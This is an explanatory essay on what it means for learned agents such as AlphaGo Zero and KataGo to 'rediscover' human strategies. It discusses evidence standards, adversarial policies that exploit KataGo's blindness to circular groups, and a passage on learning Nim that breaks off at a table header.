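# Rediscovery of Known Human Strategies as Evidence about Learned Agents

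## What it means to say that a learned system rediscovered a human strategy

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on data or experience, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. People who build and study these systems often report that one has rediscovered something humans already knew, such as an opening in Go, a way of setting prices, or a law of planetary motion. Such a report is a rediscovery claim. Readers tend to infer from the resemblance that the system will also do what people would do in a new situation, and perhaps that it works out the answer as they would.

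AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without any record of human games and prompted several such claims. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) concluded that the program "was able to rediscover much of this Go knowledge", meaning the patterns, proverbs and books that people have distilled from millions of games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* of "accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge" within days. London's *AlphaGo Zero AI teaches itself to play Go better than any human* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying, "You can see it rediscovering thousands of years of human knowledge."

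The claim that a Go system rediscovered "human knowledge" is hard to falsify. A Go proverb gives advice without specifying exactly when it applies, so almost any strong player's games will contain moves that fit it. A test needs a target rule, which is the known human strategy or law written precisely enough to determine what it prescribes in any situation. A single corner sequence comes much closer to that than "human knowledge" does, though a full rule would also have to specify when to play it.

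### How AlphaGo Zero learned

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training gradually adjusts those numbers to bring the outputs closer to a desired result. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves, and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its move probabilities form a policy, which is any assignment of probabilities to actions in each situation.

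The results came from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy according to how its actions turn out (here, who won the game). The program learned through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. Silver and colleagues started it from random moves, and it played 4.9 million games over about three days.

Before each move, the program also looked ahead using tree search. It simulated 1,600 lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it chose the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average evaluation of the positions that move has led to so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so the bonus shrinks as the move is visited more. When a simulation reached a new position, the program used the network to evaluate it and updated the averages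 for the moves along the path. After the simulations, the program was more likely to play moves with more visits.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo searched too. The novelty, as Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explains, is that AlphaGo Zero kept the outcome of each search and learned from it. Training minimised the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the actual winner (+1 or −1), v the network's estimate, π the move probabilities that the search arrived at, p the network's own move probabilities, and the last term a penalty on large parameters. The network thus drifted towards the verdicts of its own search, which made the next search stronger.

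This set-up complicates any statement about the rule the program follows, because the player combines a network with a search. The final network alone had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point advantage corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. A human-looking move might reflect something the network has learned, or something the search calculated during the game. The training also covered only the positions that arise when copies of one program play each other. Positions unlike those are off-distribution, and off-distribution testing deliberately puts the trained system into them. The formula above contains no term for such positions, so the network's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

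### Same answers, same rule, same steps

Saying that a system rediscovered a rule may mean only that the system did what the rule prescribes in the situations someone examined. In this sense, AlphaGo Zero plainly rediscovered some corner sequences. Such a claim describes what was observed and doesn't, by itself, predict what the system will do in other situations.

Behavioural equivalence is the stronger claim that the system gives the same outputs as the target rule across a stated range of situations, whether or not anyone has examined them. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) defines two configurations of a learning system as behaviourally equivalent when they induce the same predictive behaviour. It also allows a looser version in which they need to agree only "almost everywhere" with respect to the distribution of inputs, so inputs that have no chance of turning up do not count.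 The looser version suits predictions of average performance, but it suits Go less well because an opponent can steer the game towards positions that self-play never produced.

Mechanistic equivalence is stronger still, because it requires the system to produce those outputs by the same intermediate steps as the target rule. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that networks can behave similarly without being equivalent in this sense. The task is to say whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. One can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or look for duplicates, since a list of ten with no repeats must contain every number once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate.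 On a measure of how interchangeable the networks' internal activity was, different sorting procedures scored 0.43 with one another on average, while sorting and counting procedures scored 0.01.

Sun and Toneva designed the differences in, whereas He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found differences that arose from training. They trained 30 networks to read a string of binary digits and keep track of whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Every network reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two internal units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

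A fair objection is that three units may carry out the same recipe as two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to circuits in language models whose algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components implementing it changed. So "the same steps" means little until we specify how finely to describe the steps. Sorting and counting differ under any description that a person would recognise as a method, but a two-unit and a three-unit implementation may not.

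Hu and colleagues also distinguish several findings that people often conflate. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a named quantity from a network's internal activity, can show that the information is present. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or to internal activity. Even then, a component's role in the computation may remain unclear, because other components can partly compensate for the change.

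### Independence from human sources

Saying that a system "rediscovered" a strategy also implies that it did not get the strategy from people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote that the successor program "independently discovered and played common human motifs" in chess. Game records can show whether the program played these motifs, but checking whether it discovered them independently requires looking at how it was trained. A program that looked up every move in a complete human rulebook would match the target rule perfectly without discovering anything. Conversely, a program may reach a human move without help and still follow a quite different rule everywhere else.

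The threat to independence is leakage, in which the known answer reaches the system through training data, the prompt, the tools or the design. Silver and colleagues listed what they had built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules of Go, a scoring convention that works for unfinished positions, a network shaped to the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. None of these contains a corner sequence. AlphaGo Master, a sister program, used the same network architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-made features. A human opening in Master's play could be a copy, so it would be much weaker evidence of what self-play can find.

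Leakage also matters indirectly for the equivalence claims, because a system that has copied human answers will reproduce them in familiar situations even if it has no rule to apply in unfamiliar ones.

### What a match is worth as evidence

A match supports the target rule only as far as it would have been less likely under some other rule. The usual way to put a number on this is the likelihood ratio:

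P(observed answers | target rule) / P(observed answers | rival rule)

A rival rule differs from the target rule but prescribes the same answers in most ordinary situations. If the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1, the observations do not help us choose between them, however many there are. Only diagnostic cases, in which the two rules prescribe different answers, move the ratio away from 1.

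In an invented example with 1,000 positions, the target strategy and one rival strategy match on 950, so only the other 50 can distinguish between them. A tester runs the agent on all 1,000.

| | Positions | Agent agrees with target | Agent agrees with rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rules prescribe the same answer | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Diagnostic cases | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All positions | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 970 (97%) |

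A report that the agent "agrees with the human rule 98% of the time" would be accurate but nearly uninformative, because the agent also agrees with the rival rule 97% of the time. An agent that always followed the rival rule would still agree with the human rule on 95% of positions.

Calculating the ratio requires an assumption about mistakes. Suppose that an agent following either rule makes mistakes at a fixed rate e, and that in a diagnostic case a mistake always produces the other rule's answer. The agent's answers in the 950 shared positions are then equally probable under both rules and cancel out. The 50 diagnostic cases leave a ratio of ((1 − e)/e) to the power 30 − 20 = 10. With a mistake rate of 5%, that is 19¹⁰, or about six trillion to one in favour of the target.

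This result is not decisive, because both hypotheses fit the data very poorly. An agent that followed the target with a 5% slip rate should have departed from it two or three times in the diagnostic cases, but this agent did so 20 times. It should also have slipped nearly 50 times on the shared positions, where it never slipped. A third hypothesis is that the agent gets the shared positions right and chooses between the two rules at random, with equal probability, whenever they disagree. The results in the diagnostic cases alone are more than 400 billion times as probable under this hypothesis as under the target rule. Random choice would match the target in 30 or more of the 50 cases about one time in ten, so these data give little reason to think that the agent prefers the target at all.

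A likelihood ratio therefore ranks only the hypotheses that someone thought to include. Some philosophers, called likelihoodists, accept this limit as proper and hold that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Inductive Logic*). Adding rivals too freely is also a danger. Mayo (2014), in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)*, objects that anyone who hunts for long enough will find a rival that fits impressively. In the example, a "rule" consisting of the agent's exact 1,000 answers would beat every other hypothesis but predict nothing about position 1,001. Rivals deserve weight when someone can state them before seeing the answers, or has a separate reason to expect a trained system to follow them. The same standard ought to apply to the human strategy being tested, since a researcher with many strategies to choose from will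 usually find one that the system resembles.

### Does shared behaviour show a shared mechanism?

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often commit a logical fallacy when they infer mechanism from behaviour. They focus on neuroscience that compares neural networks with human behaviour and brain recordings, but their argument also applies to rediscovery claims. They reconstruct the reasoning as follows: if a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; therefore it does what humans do. This argument is valid, but they think nobody would defend its first premise once it was spelled out. The defensible premise is the converse: if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with human data. Concluding from that premise and an observed correlation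 that the model does what humans do is affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin argue that researchers do not really believe the opening conditional, and their evidence is how researchers respond when models fail. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Anyone who believed the conditional should also accept its contrapositive and count such failures against the claimed correlation, but researchers tend to say that the model needs more work. Something similar can happen with game programs, when a humanlike move is counted as rediscovery and an unhuman one as creativity. If both outcomes count as successes, no game record could be evidence against the claim.

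The logic rests on multiple realizability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that look identical from outside, one driven by clockwork and the other digital. Both show the time, but you can't learn how one works by examining the other.

One could reply that scientists seldom mean to deduce a shared mechanism from a match, only to say that the match makes one more probable. Bayes' rule can support this inference, since the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a shared mechanism makes a match nearly certain, and some of the alternatives make it less likely, then seeing the match should raise one's confidence in a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin say they do not advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and they note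 that inference to the best explanation, a respectable practice, has the same logical form as the fallacy. But they hold that the premises of a probabilistic version must also fit how models and their targets actually relate.

The reply seems right about the logic, but most of the practical difficulty remains, because the inference now depends on how probable the match would be under a different mechanism. For the two clocks, the match has probability 1 whether or not they share a mechanism, so even a million readings of the time would not change the odds. He and colleagues built an exact counterpart with two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical laws at the delay where the experimenter reads them. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the networks, but recording a single internal unit brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about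 17 trials.

Behaviour is more useful for telling mechanisms apart when they fail differently. If both clocks are left alone for a month, the clockwork one will stop because nobody has wound it. An experimenter needs some knowledge of how clocks work to know to wait that long. Guest and Martin make a related point with an example from the philosopher John Norton. The melting point of a chemical element can be inferred from one sample, but the melting point of all wax can't be inferred from one piece. The two inferences have the same form, so only facts about elements and waxes can show why the first works and the second doesn't. Generalising from 950 tested positions to all positions likewise requires facts about how trained networks behave away from their training data.

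*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a more recent critique, calls it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. It discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on results from psychology experiments, whose internal activity reportedly came to resemble human brain activity more closely. The critique's rival explanation is that the model and the people had met similar tasks, descriptions and response demands, which alone could produce the resemblance.

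### When the task leaves only one good answer

A chess position may contain only one move that avoids checkmate, and every competent player, human or machine, will find it. A competent system will almost certainly match the human move however it works, so the match is evidence of competence and hardly anything else. We should expect this kind of convergence wherever a task has one good solution and training rewards finding it. Each of Sun and Toneva's lists has only one correct answer, which is why it is so hard to distinguish networks that sort from networks that count by their outputs.

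A serious opposing argument, based on an idea of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be alike, including internally. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for certain common kinds of network, the internal states of two minimal solutions map onto each other by a linear transformation. If this held generally, success on a hard enough task would itself be evidence about mechanism. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee a minimal network, and a linear map between two networks doesn't show that either one uses the method that people use. The 30 networks of He and colleagues don't refute the argument, because it is strongest for hard tasks and tracking whether a count is odd or even is an easy one.

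Where a task has right answers, mistakes carry much of the information. Two observers who are each correct 95% of the time, and whose errors have nothing to do with each other, will still be right together or wrong together on 90.5% of trials (0.95² + 0.05²). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), used a measure called error consistency to correct for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and divides by the largest excess possible:

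κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, measured error consistency in 45 vision models that had to recognise objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those made mistakes on the same images as people as often as people do with one another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains a limit that matters for very strong systems. When both parties are perfect, there are no errors to compare, and the formula divides by zero because the expected agreement is 1.

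## Go programs: human corner sequences and a blind spot for circular groups

Strong Go programs make few mistakes that a person can recognise, so the early evidence about whether they follow human rules consisted mostly of cases where they played as humans do. The best-known cases came from AlphaGo Zero in 2017. A few years later, researchers trained an opponent to find positions that KataGo, a later program built on much the same method, gets wrong, and it found a type of position that beginners get right.

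### Corner sequences in AlphaGo Zero's games

A joseki is a sequence of corner moves that professionals consider fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues looked for five of them in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, including the small avalanche and a sequence called attach and draw back. They recorded when each one first appeared, treating rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence, and plotted how often it occurred over training.

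How to interpret a corner sequence's appearance in self-play depends on how the program generated its games. In each training cycle, the best version so far played 25,000 games against itself, and the network learned from positions in the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program chose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its search had visited them. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities before searching. Many corner sequences fall within those 30 moves, so some of the corner play in these games came from deliberate exploration.

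All five joseki appeared, but they stayed rare. The scales on the frequency plots end at values between 0.0025% and 0.4%.

Random play would almost never produce a six-move joseki, because each move has hundreds of alternatives. The appearances therefore show that the network had learned to play these moves much more often than chance, but they may not show more than that. Suppose a program plays each move of a six-move joseki only one time in ten. It will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts, or about five times in 4.9 million games with one attempt per game. A timeline of first appearances would include the joseki even though the program almost never completes it.

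A better test would start from the position after five moves of the joseki and measure how often the program plays the sixth. It would also check how the program responds when the opponent departs from the sequence, and whether the program chooses a joseki that suits the rest of the board. Professionals know all of this about a joseki, and a target rule would have to include it.

Silver and colleagues also reported which corner sequence the program played most often at different stages of training. At 10 hours it was a weak corner move. At 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner close to an opposing stone, and which is also common in professional games. The program later came to prefer a variation that professionals had not known. An observer who stopped the run at 47 hours could have concluded that self-play converges on human practice, but the program's play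 a day later would have contradicted that conclusion.

### Ladders and professional moves

A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board in which every move by the attacker threatens an immediate capture. The chase succeeds unless the fleeing stones run into a friendly stone. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. The delay was probably in part because a stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome. A beginner can find that stone by tracing the diagonal with a finger, but the program had to learn to carry the information across the whole board.

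The program learned ladders late, which shows that it reached its skill by a different route from people, but not that the finished program handled ladders differently. KataGo provides little evidence about how self-play learns ladders, because its developer deliberately introduced leakage by giving the network an input that marks the stones a ladder can capture.

Silver and colleagues found another difference by training a second network with the same architecture to predict moves in human amateur games, then testing both networks on professional games.

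| Network | Chose the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched professionals' moves more often, but AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The lower match rate could also mean that AlphaGo Zero has the same concepts as professionals but makes fewer mistakes, since a network that imitates people also learns their habits and mistakes. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the positions where the program and the professionals disagreed, not just the overall percentage.

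### What the absence of human games establishes

Nobody had supplied AlphaGo Zero with corner sequences, so the joseki in its games must have come from the game itself and the training procedure. This shows something about Go as well as the program, namely that these sequences are natural enough that a player with no access to the human tradition will try them. It doesn't show whether the player has the reasons for them that a professional would give.

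The comparison would be hard to repeat with today's professionals because they learn from programs. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, professionals study with AI for hours a day and have abandoned many traditional joseki. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, reportedly chooses the move that AI recommends 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. If a new program and a professional play the same opening in 2026, the professional may well have learned it from an older program.

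### Capture, liberties and circular groups

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many players, including professionals, use it to practise and to analyse their games. Understanding where it goes wrong requires some knowledge of Go.

Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. In this diagram, X is Black and O is White.

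```
.  .  O  O  .  .
.  O  X  X  a  .
.  .  O  O  .  .
```

The two black stones have one liberty, at a. If White plays there, both stones come off the board. If Black plays there first, the group grows to three stones and has three liberties.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even by playing first, and dead if its owner can't save it. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't, because a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other is open.

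A circular group is one whose stones link up into a closed ring, usually around some enemy stones.

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  a  X  O
O  X  O  O  b  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  c  .
```

The black ring has three liberties, at a, b and c. If White occupies all three, White captures fourteen stones. Counting the ring's liberties is in principle no harder for a person than counting those of the pair of stones in the first diagram, because the definition of a liberty doesn't depend on the group's shape. The person counts each empty point that touches the group once.

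### Training an opponent to find mistakes

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than itself. It learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as it started winning, and then gradually allowed KataGo more search.

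The first successful adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few scattered stones in territory that KataGo had otherwise secured, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Two people would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the computer scoring rules counted them, and KataGo lost. KataGo had trained on these rules, so passing was a real mistake. But it is a poor test of whether KataGo shares human concepts, because a person might well have passed in the same position.

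Wang and colleagues therefore changed KataGo's code to stop it from passing too early, and repeated the training. The new adversary won in a different way. It first placed a small group that looked dead, which KataGo surrounded with a ring of stones. Over roughly the next hundred moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside, then captured all of it. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo could have saved the ring and won the game easily. Their Go expert judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

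The adversary won most of its games even when KataGo simulated far more lines of play (visits) than it needs to beat any human.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

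The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet the adversary earned only a novice's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server. A member of the team who was new to Go also beat it. These results are the best evidence that the adversary had found a specific weakness rather than a generally stronger way of playing.

The weakness is also simple enough for a person to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, and won again after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. KataGo is therefore stronger than the best professional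 in ordinary play but weaker than a casual player in the positions Pelrine steered it into.

Other programs share the problem. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that use the AlphaZero method. Those rates are low, but a novice-strength player should win none. Wu has since tested ring positions by hand on these two programs and a third, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudge such positions. AlphaGo Zero very probably had the same blind spot while playing professional joseki.

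The search for mistakes found a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019. Comparing KataGo's moves with professional games would not have revealed it either, because the relevant positions hardly ever occur in those games. But such a search rewards wins, not disagreements with a stated human rule, so someone still has to work out what the program got wrong. It can also miss errors that never lose a game. Winning from the starting position is a weaker achievement than playing every position correctly, a distinction that can be made exact in the simple game of Nim.

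### Why rings cause trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, meaning that it processed the board in layers, and in each layer a point received information only from its immediate neighbours. Such a network could count the liberties of a large group by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties next to it.

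This works for a group that branches like a tree, since each liberty reaches the total by only one path. In a ring, the total can pass all the way round and count the same liberties again. For the black ring in the diagram above, a tally that counted each liberty once per lap would be three after one lap and six after two. The program would then evaluate the ring as not urgently needing defense.

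In this explanation, the target rule counts the distinct empty points next to the group. The rival rule adds up the liberties along the connections between stones, with a correction for points that touch the group on several sides. The two rules agree on any group without a large loop. The network can handle small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, because they are very common and fit within a few layers. Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network in the more complicated rule. He was over 70% confident in the general picture.

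The best evidence that the error depends on the closed ring comes from edited positions. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when one breaks the ring, even if the enemy group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues made the edits as small as they could, changing the colour of a single stone or a neighbouring pair, or moving one stone by one point. They chose positions in which the edit left the best moves and the status of every group unchanged, and hardly affected the score. Many versions of KataGo still gave the original and edited boards dramatically different evaluations. Because these experiments change the input directly, they tie the error to the ring much more firmly than a collection of lost games could.

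Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on the paired boards. The version they studied has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. Those channels showed no such difference when Wang and colleagues changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. The channels also stood out in a comparison between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions.

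The comparison doesn't establish that layer 26 is where KataGo miscounts, because nobody changed the activity in those channels to see whether the evaluation would improve. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may only be the part of the network that the error affects most. The original and retrained networks begin to differ earlier, noticeably around layer 16 and more strongly around layer 21. Researchers could settle the question by copying the channel values from the broken-ring board into the network while it evaluates the intact ring, then checking whether its evaluation reflects the danger.

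### Repairs and renewed attacks

If the problem was that rings were too rare in training, adding them should help. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

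In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly. For each repair, they then trained a new adversary or continued training an old one.

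| Network under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after 1.4 years of ring positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

None of the repairs held, but the rows can't be used to rank them because each network faced a different adversary. In the first three rows, the adversary used only 9% to 26% as much training computation as its target. The vision transformer is a less impressive target because it had trained only briefly, though it did reach the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

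The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If the fault came from passing totals between neighbouring points, a network without that restriction should not have it. But even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the relevant positions. The result is still consistent with the idea of a rival counting rule, since a transformer could also learn a shortcut that works for nearly all groups, but it removes the reason to think that convolution in particular produces the shortcut.

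KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 experiments, put more weight on the variety of ring positions. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. These features combine into a huge number of fights, and an adversary needs to find only one that the repair missed. Self-play explores the corresponding fights between ordinary groups reasonably well, but the network doesn't transfer enough of that knowledge to rings.

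One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries exploited a weakness that doesn't involve rings, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. It set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back, although the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. KataGo's network receives the repetition rule as an input, but its developer found that changing this input didn't change the predictions in these positions. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes this weakness more easily than the one involving rings.

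*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a book problem that requires a rare manoeuvre called ishinoshita, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. After one of the moves in the problem, an AlphaZero-style network rated White's position at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black wins. This fits the view that networks learn rare patterns poorly from self-play. It is weaker evidence of a difference between networks and people than the circular-group blind spot, because experienced players also find the problem hard.

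The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, so the win rates above are for older versions. Retrained adversaries have often broken earlier repairs, so showing that the newer networks are safe would require retraining adversaries against them, not just testing them against old ones.

### A missing concept or a local defect

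Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". On this reading, KataGo lacks the human concept of a group's liberties and has something else that gives the same answers in ordinary games. Alternatively, KataGo may have the concept but misapply it to circular groups because of one faulty component.

Some evidence supports the local-defect reading. KataGo judges captures correctly in a very wide range of positions, including difficult ones with surrounded groups, and moving a single stone can restore a correct judgement. In the layer-26 comparison, some channels respond very differently to a closed ring and a broken one, which is some evidence against the claim that the network fails to represent rings at all. However, those channels may only reflect the resulting miscount. A probe could find information about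 rings in them either way, and the search for human concepts in chess programs has the same problem.

People also miscount liberties, but we don't usually conclude that they lack the concept, partly because they can recount. KataGo's nearest equivalent is to search longer, which sometimes works. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games against the fully trained adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Longer search differs from a recount because the same network evaluates the positions along the way, so the mistake can persist until the search reaches the capture.

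The repairs are the best test because the two readings predict different results. If KataGo had the general concept and one faulty component, then training on some rings should have fixed the others too. A person who learns that rings obey the ordinary rule can apply it to a ring of any size. KataGo improved on the rings it had trained on but kept losing to variants that, as Tseng and colleagues note, are about equally easy for a person to defend against. In the ring attacks they illustrate, an amateur could capture the small group inside before losing the ring.

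This favours the view that KataGo never had the human rule for liberties, only one or more rules that match it on nearly all the groups that arise in self-play. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has traced the counting procedure through the network. Whatever the mechanism, the versions tested are not behaviourally equivalent to a player who understands capture when the comparison includes positions that an opponent can deliberately bring about.

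## Nim: a simple winning rule that self-play fails to find

In Nim, a short calculation gives every winning move in any position, so researchers can check a learned player against the exact rule. Nobody can write down the best move for every position in Go, so researchers had to infer KataGo's trouble with rings from lost games and edited boards.

The players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

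### Bouton's rule

Bouton (1901) gave the winning rule and proved it in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. A player wins by always leaving the opponent a nim-sum of zero. To compute the nim-sum, the player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and adds each column without carrying, so that a column comes to 0 if it has an even number of ones and 1 if odd.

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
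| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here the nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9, so the player to move can win. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves an even number of ones in every column. No other move works, because only that heap has a one in the eights column, and zero is the only size that balances the other four heaps.

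If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes the digits of just one heap and so makes at least one column odd. If it isn't zero, the player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, change that 1 to a 0, and set the digits to its right so that every column is even. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal. A player who once leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so on every later turn, and because the empty table has a nim-sum of zero, only that player can empty it.

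Suppose a cloth covers the largest heap, which holds anything from zero to nine counters. The other four heaps can have a nim-sum of at most 7, so exactly one of the ten possible sizes makes the position lost for the player to move. If all ten sizes are equally likely, that player is winning with probability 9/10 whatever the visible heaps contain, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning. (If a smaller heap is covered instead, there can be a clue: a visible heap of eight or nine means the player to move is winning, because the other heaps are too small to balance it.) In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) contrast Nim with Go and chess, where a partly covered board usually still gives some idea of who is ahead.

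Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity function of the digits in its column, which means it depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any one of those digits reverses the result, so a network that uses most of them may do no better than one that ignores them all. This makes parity hard to learn through small adjustments to the network.

### An AlphaZero-style player on three boards

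In *AI Challenge* (2017), the mathematical logician Friedman asked whether a computer could learn to play Nim perfectly without being given the strategy. Zhou and Riis tested self-play combined with tree search, the approach that had succeeded in Go. Their agent used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The input was the board written as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each counter still present and a marker between heaps.

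| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy | Policy network's first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
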